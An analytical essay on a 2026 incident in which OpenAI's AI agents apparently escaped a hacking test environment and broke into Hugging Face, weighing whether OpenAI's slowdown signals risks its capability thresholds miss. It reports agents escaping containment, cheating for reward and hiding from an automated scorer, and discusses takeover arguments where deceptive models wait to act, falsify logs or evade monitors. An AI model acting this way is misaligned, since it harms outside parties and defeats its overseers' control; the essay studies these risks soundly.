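# AI warning shots and company slowdowns: what a pause after an incident says about risks that capability thresholds miss

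## The question and the terms it needs

An AI warning shot is an event that falls short of a catastrophe and that people take, or ought to take, as evidence of a larger danger. OpenAI used the phrase in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) for an incident of its own in July 2026. While the company was testing how well its models could hack, its AI agents escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are models that run in a loop with software tools, so they can take many actions towards a goal without step-by-step instructions. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had slowed down. It had stopped one stage of training on its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It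 also said it needed a broader approach to safety that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", its policy listing the dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them.

One can read this as a hole in one company's test set-up, since repaired, as a safety policy doing its job, or as a sign of a danger that such policies do not measure. OpenAI's statements leave all three readings open, because it gave two reasons for slowing down. One was the break-in. The other was preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the highest danger level in its policy. OpenAI says Astra had no part in the break-in. When it argued for a broader approach, the company pointed to signals from its upcoming models. It also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI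 says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The popular version, in which the break-in caused the slowdown and the slowdown exposed a gap in the policy, is therefore simpler than anything OpenAI has said.

### How a company makes a frontier model, and where it can stop

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The first stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a very large amount of data. This stage is the slowest and most expensive, and a company can choose not to start it. In November 2026, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until at least January, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, according to UA.News' *A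 six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research runs continued during the delay.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks, and the training software rewards it for succeeding, which makes it more likely to repeat what it did. A model learns much of its skill as an agent this way, but it can also learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward. OpenAI paused RL for two weeks.

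Developers evaluate a model throughout this process, testing half-trained snapshots as well as the final model, to learn what it can do and what safeguards it will need. Next comes internal use, when employees put the model to practical work such as writing code, and then release to customers. A company can hold a model back at either point. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) groups the process into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and mentions a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that the company held back. After the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then let the work resume one workload at a time.

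Outsiders mostly notice a delayed release, because it changes the release cadence, the interval between a company's successive models. But people inside the company can go on training and testing a model that customers cannot use. OpenAI built the model behind most of the July activity for research and never planned to release it, so delaying a release would not have stopped the break-in. Saying that a company slowed down therefore means little without specifying which stage it slowed and for how long.

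### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each area, OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it requires stronger safeguards or a halt. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release and tighter security during development. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has worked out what adequate safeguards would be. The framework is deliberately limited to risks of "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

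All of these thresholds concern capability, which is what a model is able to do. Propensity is what it tends to do when it has the choice. For example, any competent locksmith can open a stranger's front door, but very few do. OpenAI runs its capability tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it.

The July incident illustrates the difference unusually clearly. Afterwards, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would compromise the surrounding infrastructure while working on the same set of hacking tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the ordinary ChatGPT product, even though nobody had removed any of its hacking skill. The exact multiple deserves little weight because it comes from OpenAI's own test, designed after the incident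 for one kind of misbehaviour, but a drop that large is hard to explain as noise.

The 2025 framework mentions propensity, but no High or Critical threshold depends on it. OpenAI listed "Research Categories", areas it wanted to study further, and defined two of them (underperforming on safety tests, and undermining safeguards) by a model's "ability and propensity". It also described safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developer's intentions. A company might prefer to base thresholds on ability because a tendency can change with a new set of instructions, while an ability stays demonstrated once a model has shown it. OpenAI also required that anything it tracked be measurable.

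### Two senses of "systemic risk"

For the argument about the slowdown, a risk is systemic when its cause lies in how developers train, test and run frontier models, so that the same problem recurs across models or companies. For example, a training method that every firm uses and that unintentionally rewards cheating would create a systemic risk, whereas a badly configured server at one firm is a local fault.

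European law uses "systemic risk" in a different sense. Under the EU AI Act's *Recital 111*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". A model counts as presenting them if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if its reach gives it a significant impact on the European market. The fuller text in the European Commission's *Recital 111* adds that regulators presume the risk is present above a set amount of computation. One company's model can therefore meet this definition even if nothing is shared between companies. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market, which on its face would leave out the research model that drove the July break-in.

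OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a compliance document separate from its Preparedness Framework, also uses the term "systemic risks", but in the European legal sense. Its use of the term is not an admission that the industry shares a common fault.

### The argument, step by step

Written out, the case for treating the slowdown as evidence of a wider danger goes like this:

1. A serious incident occurred.
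2. The developer slowed down.
3. It would not have slowed down unless it saw a serious risk.
4. Its capability thresholds did not capture that risk.
5. So the risk is systemic.

Investigations provide good evidence that the incident occurred. OpenAI published a technical report, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, published their own. But independent scrutiny was limited. *'Warning shots' for AI*, from 80,000 Hours, notes that the outside investigators had six days of supervised access, and that there was still no independent account of the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

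The main evidence for the slowdown is the company's own account, and outsiders can check little of it. Forlini reported that smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products all continued, so "slowdown" here means something well short of a stop.

The claim that a company would not slow down without seeing a serious risk rests on reasoning about incentives. Economists call an action a costly signal when it reveals private information because the action would not be worthwhile for someone who lacked that information. Slowing down does seem to set a company back. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told The Verge that a voluntary slowdown worsens a company's position in the race. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei calling his own six-week delay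 "very substantial" in a field where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The cost of a pause does not by itself show what the company saw, however. OpenAI had already promised to halt development at Critical and may have been keeping that promise. It was also rebuilding the systems on which it trains its models, and it was under pressure. According to 80,000 Hours' chronology, by the time of the August announcement 1,386 employees of frontier companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown, and 30 members of Congress had written to OpenAI with questions. Any of these could lead a company to pause without new private knowledge of danger. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a theory of what pauses reveal and a record of who paused what, and when.

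Comparing the framework with the events shows that the thresholds did not entirely miss the risk. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra the first model to meet the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, so at least some of the caution followed from a threshold that worked. eWeek reports that Alan Chan, a research fellow at the institute GovAI, thought the slowdown broadly fitted the published framework.

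OpenAI's own remark about going beyond the framework is a weaker concession on this point than it seems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August, but OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update it before any of its models reached Critical. Astra was approaching that level, so a rewrite was due anyway.

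The conclusion that the risk is systemic does not follow from the other four claims, even if they are all true, because a gap in one company's policy may be unique to that company. Incidents at other developers with the same cause would support the conclusion, as would controlled tests in which models from several companies misbehave in the same way. There is some reason to look for such evidence, since Ruwitch notes in *OpenAI says it will slow its AI model development* that Anthropic and Meta had also reported security breaches involving agents. OpenAI has called alignment a challenge for the whole field. That may well be right, but a company that didn't want to be seen as the only one with the problem would also say so.

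### Three ways a risk can lie beyond a threshold

"Beyond the framework" can mean at least three different things, and each calls for a different repair.

The threshold may measure the wrong thing, in which case the fix is a new measurement. A limit on hacking ability does not detect whether a model has become more inclined to use that ability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, raised a related worry that, because cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, a badly set cyber threshold would also make those safeguards unreliable. The result also depends on what counts as "a model". In July, agents that were supposed to work alone pooled their discoveries and computing power, and OpenAI judged that this took them well beyond what any single agent might have achieved. Testing one agent at a time would have understated the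 danger even if the test of hacking skill had been perfect.

Or the threshold may apply at the wrong stage. OpenAI tied its 2025 testing mainly to deployments, meaning models it planned to release and agents it put to significant use internally. It could also test a model earlier in development if its forecasts pointed to a severe risk. But developers use capability evaluations to find out which level a model has reached, so safeguards that depend on the result come too late to protect the evaluation itself. In July, OpenAI was running the evaluation with weaker safeguards than its products have and without the automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The company has more or less accepted this point. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* asks California to amend its frontier AI law so that developers must monitor models during training and evaluation. This change would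 apply existing safeguards earlier and would not require a new theory of what to measure.

The remaining possibility is that a model crossed the threshold and nobody recognised it. Several outside experts suggested this within days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought the July model looked "awfully like" one that met the Critical criteria, and the founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that a plain reading of the criteria would make it Critical. OpenAI did not directly answer whether the model met them. It later called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, which implies that it had never given the July model that designation.

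OpenAI's definition of Critical can support either side. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, and the Midas Project's founder conceded that the July exploits might not have been severe enough. But a model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. Under that second test, the dispute is over whether Hugging Face was well defended and whether the attack was novel, and the severity of each flaw doesn't matter. The decision also depends on judgment and not on a test score. An internal group of OpenAI leaders weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, which company leadership can overrule, and OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. If Calvin is right, the Critical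 threshold covered the July break-in and OpenAI did not apply it, so the break-in is a poor example of a risk that thresholds miss.

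## What counts as a warning shot

OpenAI and many people outside the company called the July break-in a warning shot, but they didn't necessarily mean the same thing. Some people use the phrase for an event that does real damage, some for an event that is good evidence of a larger danger, and some for an event that gets others to act. Much of the dispute over whether the break-in qualifies comes from people using different definitions.

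### Harm, evidence and effect

All three meanings appear in one forum discussion from the GPT-3 era, under Evan Hubinger's *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*. Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had written that a warning shot was unlikely for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while hiding some other goal. Readers disagreed, and a long exchange showed that they were using different definitions.

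Hubinger defined a warning shot for a problem as a situation in which a deployed model causes "obvious, real-world harm" because of that problem. Catching a deceptive model in the lab would not count. He compared the lab case to studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory, and a warning shot to having Chernobyl as an example.

His main critic in the thread set a much lower bar, which was mostly whether an event could create agreement among experts. The critic counted a well-known video game case as a minor warning shot about badly chosen rewards. An AI playing a boat-racing game ran up points instead of finishing the race, because its designers had rewarded the wrong thing. One comment suggested just saying "evidence" instead of "warning shot".

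Another participant, who defended Hubinger's argument, thought evidence was beside the point. There would be plenty of it, and the boat race was already some. A warning shot had to wake up people who had ignored the evidence, which probably meant that someone had to die or that millions of dollars had to be lost. (This participant later moved towards the critic's usage.)

Hubinger's defender also separated "strong" warning shots, in which an AI tries to take over the world and fails, from "weak" ones, meaning anything less. Weak ones would probably make institutions only moderately more careful. The critic doubted that many people expected strong ones at all, and thought weak ones could bring a major increase in caution if people weren't already being careful. The critic then put numbers on a scale of severity:

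- 95% for incidents that do some damage, mostly to trust
- 90% for incidents comparable to crimes
- 60% for incidents that do a lot of damage and make huge news
- 20% for a failed attempt to take over the world

These are one person's guesses. They assume that AI abilities grow without a sudden jump, and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AI systems capable of that much damage are doing a significant amount of work.

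Of the three definitions, the one based on evidence is the easiest to state exactly. An event E is a warning about a hypothesis H if E is more likely when H is true than when H is false. Bayes' theorem then gives the size of the change:

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

Suppose H is the claim that current training methods produce agents that break rules to get a good score. Someone who gave H a 10% chance, and who thinks the event is three times as likely if H is true as if it is false, should move to 25%. Someone who started at 90% should move only to about 96%. The amount of damage doesn't directly affect this calculation, so a laboratory result that did little damage can be better evidence than an accident that did a lot, if the accident would have happened whether or not H is true.

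### Is a warning shot just a conclusion?

In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, Gwern objects to the whole idea of a warning shot, calling it "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Gwern was writing about Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened its users. Some people found Sydney alarming, and others saw an easily patched bug. Anyone who promises to take AI deception seriously after a warning shot has therefore promised very little, because they still decide what counts as one.

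Gwern adds that a real warning shot would probably look harmless. If something terrible happened, we would call it a disaster. So early attempts at deception will seem clumsy and even cute, like a small child threatening to kill you, and people will patch the behaviour and get used to it. (This usage is close to the opposite of Hubinger's, since Hubinger requires damage and Gwern rules it out.)

The newsletter Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* takes a related view from a policy perspective, calling warning shots "engineered, human creations", in effect a social construct. Its main evidence is that similar earlier incidents drew little reaction. In April, Anthropic had disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview could break out of its test environment, but the disclosure was deep inside a 244-page document. The newsletter suggests that the July incident drew attention partly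 because companies with authority stressed that it mattered.

I think these objections rule out the effect definition as a guide to danger, though it may be useful in political science. If a warning shot is whatever changes people's minds, waiting for one before changing your own is circular, and a company can create or prevent one by how it words its announcement.

The evidence definition mostly holds up. Whether an event is more likely under one hypothesis than another doesn't depend on whether anyone finds it convincing, and people can argue about it before the event happens. Gwern is right that the answer is a conclusion, but so is a doctor's judgment that a rash is a symptom of measles. The doctor bases that judgment on the rash and on what doctors know about measles, and can be wrong. Digital Spirits relies on the same difference between evidence and people's response to it when it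 complains that people ignored earlier warnings, because nobody could ignore a warning that existed only once people heeded it.

Part of Gwern's objection still stands, because the probabilities are themselves judgments. Two careful people with different views of how AI works can disagree about how surprising an incident is, and the formula won't settle the disagreement. Writing down their expectations beforehand helps, because then neither can adjust them to fit what happened.

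Gwern observes that people read the close calls of the Cold War either as proof that we came near to nuclear war or as proof that the danger was overblown, since no war followed. Both readings are partly right, because the risk depends on how often close calls happen and how likely each one is to turn into a disaster. Ten close calls without a disaster are strong evidence against a 50% chance of disaster each time, since the odds of avoiding disaster all ten times would be about one in a thousand. But if the chance were 5% each time, we'd see the same record about 60% of the time. At ten close calls a year, that would still leave roughly a 40% chance of disaster in the following year.

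### The argument that no clear warning will come

Hubinger was also pessimistic about deception because he expected advanced AI systems to be very similar to one another. Training one is so expensive, he argued, that most organisations would copy or license an existing system. If the first such system is deceptive and its developer misses this during training, the others will probably be deceptive too, with similar goals. They would have no reason to act early and separately. They could wait until acting together was likely to succeed, and by then nobody could undo the result.

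His defender in the thread explained the point using three skills: taking over the world, deceiving people, and knowing whether you can take over yet. If all three improve gradually but the last two arrive first, the first takeover attempt succeeds, because no AI tries until it is ready. Sensible mutineers likewise keep quiet until there are enough of them, so a ship's captain may see nothing unusual until the day of the mutiny.

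*Will there be warning shots?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." It argues that any disaster we survive will almost necessarily come from a much weaker AI, so people can dismiss it as irrelevant to stronger ones. It adds that harm doesn't grow in proportion to ability, so we shouldn't expect an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence to destroy a tenth of the planet.

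One of the two main replies is that AI abilities are uneven. The mutiny argument works only if deception and self-knowledge mature before the other dangerous skills, and Hubinger's critic saw no reason why a system inclined to deceive should also be good at hiding it. A model might be excellent at hacking and still badly misjudge what people can see. The critic's other reply was that humans deceive each other all the time for goals much smaller than world domination, and the critic expected the same of AI. For example, a system might trick a chief executive into handing over the company's money.

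The July incident supports this reply. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra, a METR researcher and one of the three outside investigators, said the agents did extremely sophisticated things to cheat but "seemed completely uninterested in covering their tracks from humans". So sophisticated cheating arrived before concealment from humans, which is roughly the order that the no-warning argument rules out.

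The other reply is that developers retrain and replace their models constantly. If a model with a hidden goal expects to be replaced next month, it has a reason to act now even if the odds are poor, and such an attempt would probably be visible. Hubinger accepted that this could produce a warning but thought it unlikely in his scenario, because the replacement would probably have similar goals and the old model would then lose little by waiting. His argument depends on how similar the two models' goals would be, and nobody in the thread had much evidence about that.

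Both replies are reasons to expect some warnings. They are much weaker reasons to expect one about the most dangerous systems, because the first wouldn't apply to a system that was good enough at hiding, and the second wouldn't apply to a patient one. Hubinger agreed that if findings made during training counted as warning shots, his argument gave no reason to expect fewer of them.

Even people who expect warning shots have reason not to base a policy on them. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies describes a hypothetical terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies could respond that they must now build a defensive AI faster, so the disaster would speed up the AI development its victims might have wanted to stop. The book's companion also cites the American invasion of Iraq after the September 11 attacks, which Iraq had not carried out. Some officials already wanted to remove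 the Iraqi government, and the attacks gave them an opening. A shock tends to help whoever has a plan ready, even if the plan doesn't address the cause of the shock.

According to that companion page, AI developers would also be unlikely to learn much from an accident. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to particular wires and a leaky cooling line. When an AI misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

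### The July break-in under each definition

| Definition of a warning shot | Does the July break-in qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A deployed model causes obvious real-world harm | Borderline | It harmed an outside company, but the models were under test |
| Someone dies, or losses run into millions | Probably not | The known damage was compromised credentials and a clean-up |
| An AI tries to take over the world and fails | No | The agents were trying to do well on a test |
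| Nothing bad happens, but it could have | No | Something bad did happen |
| The event is good evidence of a larger danger | Yes, for some dangers | It depends on the danger and on what the observer already expected |
| The event changes what people do | Yes, increasingly through August | Officials demanded answers |

The incident is a borderline case because Hubinger's test includes the word "deployed". He presumably assumed that a model still in the lab couldn't hurt anyone outside it, but in July one did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company revoked credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement. Without the word "deployed", the break-in passes Hubinger's test fairly easily as a warning about agents that cheat. It fits less well as a warning about deception, because his example was a model actively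 evading detection, and these agents were hiding from an automated scorer, not from people.

Under the effect definition, whether the same event counted as a warning shot changed over the summer as reactions to it changed. In July, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what had happened. On 3 August, according to Digital Spirits, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee called in OpenAI's chief executive for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its data. In late August, the outside investigators published their 91-page report, and Platformer described a fresh wave of alarm within hours. The effect was still uneven. The forum post *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes its writer's change of mind, but also the writer's impression that society was mostly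 not waking up.

### The clearest warning, or nothing new?

Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that this "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get" for loss of control. She expects later agents to pay more attention to the people around them, perhaps because developers will train them on human judgments. Such agents might do far more damage inside a company, for instance by secretly taking over computing power or corrupting the training data of future models, without attacking an outsider who would notice. They might also succeed in falsifying the logs investigators rely on. If models stop reasoning in readable English, investigators might have to ask another AI what happened, with no way to check the answer.

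Publicity could make this worse. *We need a global training cutoff of April 2026*, a forum post, proposes keeping everything written since the attack out of training data, because future models could learn from it how people caught the agents and reacted. Nobody has shown that models would use the information this way, but the possibility is some reason to think the next incident will differ from this one.

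Cotra studies this kind of risk for a living, so the title of her Planned Obsolescence post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, is itself useful evidence. Another post, *Alone again facing the possibility of AI takeover*, quotes her as feeling that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. That estimate is hard to use because there is no agreed scale for measuring the distance. Her claim about visibility is more useful because it can be tested. If the next few serious incidents are just as easy to see and reconstruct, she will have been too pessimistic.

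Digital Spirits takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that little about the incident was new. Besides the Mythos escape, it lists a Chinese state hacking group that used Anthropic's Claude Code to automate most of its work, and an attack on nine Mexican government agencies in which AI did about three quarters of the work. But in the two hacking cases a person chose the target and used the AI as a tool, so they are evidence of capability more than of propensity. The Mythos case is a closer precedent. The newsletter also acknowledges in a footnote that OpenAI's model did something new when it found and used a previously unknown software flaw. The newsletter appeared in early August, before the investigators had described how the agents worked together.

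Some people inside OpenAI were apparently less surprised. *More on an internal OpenAI model hacking into HuggingFace* quotes an anonymous employee who told Harry Booth that the incident looked like a big warning shot from outside, but that related incidents had been happening internally for a while. But Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* describes the OpenAI researcher known as Roon as seeming "spooked".

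### A working test

These reactions are easier to compare if we ask which hypotheses the event made more likely, and who had already predicted it. The two questions are connected. Bayes' theorem can also be written as

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

and P(E | H) can't be more than 1. So if you gave an event a 90% chance of happening, seeing it can raise your belief in any hypothesis by at most a ninth. If you gave it 5%, your belief could rise up to twentyfold. Cotra's alarm and the calm of an OpenAI insider could therefore both be reasonable responses to the same facts. What isn't reasonable is to say that you saw it coming all along and that it has now transformed your view of the danger.

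Some earlier predictions are specific enough to check. Hubinger's critic gave a 90% chance to a misbehaving AI doing something comparable to a crime, and breaking into a company's servers fits, although the category is loose. Gwern expected warning shots to look amateurish, but this one did not. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicted in 2025 that it wouldn't be news when AIs tried a little harder to escape, but this incident was news for weeks.

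The event comes close to settling that AI agents can carry out an attack on a real company without a person directing them. Platformer called it the first publicly known case of its kind. The event is also strong evidence that OpenAI's containment and monitoring were poor. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, goes further and calls the incident more a systems problem than an alignment problem. That may be the right emphasis for an engineer deciding what to fix first, but weak containment doesn't explain why the agents were trying to get out. The event should therefore also raise our estimate of the probability that training had given them a tendency to break rules for a score.

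The break-in alone is weak evidence about whether other companies' models share that tendency. The three similar incidents that Anthropic found in its own records, which Digital Spirits also reports, are more direct evidence. We can learn very little from the break-in about whether any model is secretly planning a takeover because, if Hubinger is right, such a model would have avoided drawing attention.

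## What a slowdown can and cannot reveal, in theory

The July break-in and OpenAI's August slowdown are evidence about different things. The break-in happened on real computers, so an investigator with the logs can ask how close it came to something worse. OpenAI's leaders decided on the slowdown, so how much we learn from it depends on what they knew and what other pressures they faced. The two events are easy to confuse because they happened close together, and anyone who confuses them will probably count the break-in twice.

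### From one incident to the wider danger

Nuclear regulators use a method called accident precursor analysis to judge how close an incident came to disaster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started its programme in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island damaged a reactor's core. Analysts begin with a real incident at a power plant. They treat whatever failed as failed, then estimate how likely the remaining safety systems were to fail too, even though they worked on the day. For example, if a backup pump started during the incident but fails to start one time in a hundred, the analyst still enters a 1% chance of failure.

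NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) gives two versions of the calculation. The simpler one is for an event that could have set off an accident, such as a power cut at the plant. Analysts work out the conditional core damage probability (CCDP):

CCDP = P(core damage | the event and the failures that came with it)

Sometimes nothing sets off an accident, but safety equipment was broken for a while and would have been useless if needed. Analysts then work out how much the broken equipment added to the risk over that period:

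ΔCDP = CCDP − CDP

Here CCDP is the probability of core damage during the period with the equipment broken, and CDP is the probability for the same period with it working. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio is a well-documented example. In 2002, its operator found that leaks had eaten a cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the reactor's coolant over an area of about 16.5 square inches. Later that year, the operator also found that debris could have blocked the sump, a drain that collects spilled cooling water for pumps to recirculate, and that any debris reaching those pumps would probably have broken some of them.

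The lining held, and nothing happened. But NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) put the added probability of core damage, over the year before the discovery, at 6 in 1,000. The most important chain of events had three links:

- The lid gives way and causes a large leak: 3% over the year, compared with an ordinary figure of 5 in a million
- Debris blocks the sump: 20%
- The operators fail to get the sump working again: 80%

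Multiplying these gives 0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0048, which is most of the total. Because these factors multiply, it would be a mistake to assess the faults separately. With an ordinary lid, the blocked sump added only a few millionths to the risk, or a few hundred-thousandths on harsher assumptions, because the plant would almost never have needed the sump.

These numbers are less certain than they look. The 3% came partly from asking experts how fast the cavity had grown, and different assumptions about the sump could move the final estimate from several in 1,000 to several in 100. Even so, the method is good enough to distinguish Davis-Besse from the worst event on the NRC's list, a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant, which the NRC estimates had a 40% chance of causing core damage.

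### Why nobody can yet do this for AI

We could try the same calculation for the July break-in. The outcome to avoid might be what OpenAI calls severe harm, and three barriers might have prevented it: the agents had no reason to do serious damage, people might have stopped them in time, and the victims might have recovered. If each barrier had a 10% chance of failing, the chance of severe harm would be 1 in 1,000. If each had a 30% chance, it would be 27 in 1,000. I made up the 10% and 30% figures, and nobody else has much better estimates.

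*Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes how analysts examined about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 for the first precursor report and found 169 precursors. They could estimate how often a system failed because they knew roughly how often plants had tested or used it. For AI agents, there is no public count of test runs, or of how many ended with an agent going somewhere it shouldn't.

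The nuclear data exist because the law requires plants to report such events. The NRC also keeps inspectors permanently at each plant, so a failure to report would probably be discovered, and the penalties are severe. By contrast, the public learned of Anthropic's three similar incidents because the company reviewed its own records, which means companies that don't review theirs will seem safer than those that do.

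Analysts also need a fairly complete model of the ways an accident could unfold. Sattison points out that if a noteworthy event doesn't fit the model, the model may be inadequate. This happens even in a mature industry. More than two decades after the programme began, Davis-Besse suffered a type of damage that the agency had not foreseen, according to NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. In 1990, analysts identified 28 precursors but set aside 53 other potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or there was too little information about them.

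Multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities together also assumes that the barriers fail more or less independently, and more data wouldn't fix that. Nuclear models allow for shared causes of failure, but not for equipment that has goals. A pump is no more likely to break when its operator is distracted, but an agent that wanted to do harm might also hide from its monitors and interfere with the recovery. If there were a 5% chance of such an agent, and it would nearly always get past the other two barriers, the combined probability would be close to 5%, not 1 in 1,000.

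Moving from one plant to a whole industry takes another step. The NRC programme set out to do this, and its analysts estimated an industry-wide rate of severe core damage of 2.3 in 1,000 per reactor per year for 1969 to 1979. They could pool the evidence because American commercial reactors came in two basic designs. According to Sattison, a model that is too specific to one plant has too little data behind it, while one that is too general yields few useful insights. Someone who calls the July risk systemic needs to show that the frontier developers' models resemble each other as closely as reactors of the same design.

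The exercise can still be useful despite these limits. The NRC's early models were crude and covered only four ways for an accident to start. An equally crude version for AI would at least make people write down which barriers they were relying on, so that someone could test them.

### What makes an action a signal

Precursor analysis doesn't help with the slowdown, because there we want to know what OpenAI had seen that outsiders had not. For that we can use the idea of costly signals, introduced in the first section. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) summarises the work on them for which the economist Michael Spence shared a Nobel prize that year.

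Spence's main example was education. Econlib's *Michael Spence* describes workers who know more about their own productivity than an employer does. Suppose a degree brings $50,000 in extra pay. It costs productive workers $30,000 in money and effort, and everyone else $70,000 because they find studying harder. Only productive workers will get the degree, so an employer can use it to identify them even if the course taught nothing useful. But an expensive action isn't always informative. If the costs fall to $10,000 and $40,000, everyone gets a degree and employers learn nothing from it.

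A pause in AI development differs from a degree in one respect. The delay costs a company about the same whether or not it has seen something alarming. What changes is the benefit, because a company that has seen a danger expects the pause to prevent an accident. We can write this down. Let D be the cost of slowing, L the loss the company would suffer in an accident that slowing would prevent, p the probability it privately gives to that accident, and B any other benefit of slowing, such as good publicity or fewer legal problems. A self-interested company slows down if

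p × L + B > D, which is the same as p > (D − B) / L

For example, if slowing costs $1 billion and the accident would cost $20 billion, the company slows only if it thinks the chance of an accident is above 5%, so we could infer that belief from a slowdown. If slowing also brings $800 million of other benefits, the cut-off drops to 1%. If the other benefits are worth more than the delay costs, the company will slow even when it sees no danger.

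L is the company's own loss. A danger that would mostly hurt other people adds much to L only if the company cares about them or expects to pay for the damage. A company could therefore be alarmed about its own legal exposure while ignoring a much bigger danger to everyone else.

OpenAI did not say how large D was in August, though it spoke of great cost and delays. Experts told Forlini that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is not much for a frontier developer. The delay itself probably cost far more. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by whatever it monitors.

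These costs work in different ways. In a 2023 brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner divide costly signals into four types:

- Tying hands: a public commitment that is costly to break, such as OpenAI's promise to halt at Critical
- Sunk costs: costs priced in from the start, such as the researchers' time lost in a two-week pause
- Installment costs: costs that continue into the future, such as the extra monitoring
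- Reducible costs: costs paid up front that the company can earn back, such as security work that also protects its products

The August examples are mine, and they fit only loosely. OpenAI's ongoing spending on monitoring may be a better sign of what it believes than the pause, since a company that only wanted to look careful for two weeks would have little reason to keep spending. But OpenAI had just discovered that it badly needed better monitoring, and would have wanted it anyway. The brief also warns that not all signals are intentional and that audiences can misread them.

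### A worked example

We can also turn this reasoning into a probability with Bayes' theorem, which the previous section used for the break-in. Suppose, for illustration, that after the break-in but before the slowdown, we think there is a 30% chance of a serious risk that the company's thresholds don't measure. If the risk exists, the company has a 60% chance of slowing down. (It might not notice the risk, or might notice and carry on.) If the risk doesn't exist, the company has a 30% chance of slowing down for some other reason.

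Imagine 100 companies in this position. Thirty of them have the hidden risk, and 18 of those slow down. Seventy don't have it, and 21 of those slow down. So 39 companies slow down, and 18 of them have the hidden risk, which is 46%. As a formula:

P(risk | slowdown) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 46%

The answer depends heavily on how likely companies are to slow down when there is no hidden risk:

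| Illustrative situation | Chance of slowing if the risk exists | Chance of slowing if it doesn't | Probability of the risk after a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some ordinary reasons to slow | 60% | 30% | 46% |
| Publicity or the law pushes companies to slow | 60% | 50% | 34% |
| Slowing is costly and nobody demanded it | 60% | 10% | 72% |

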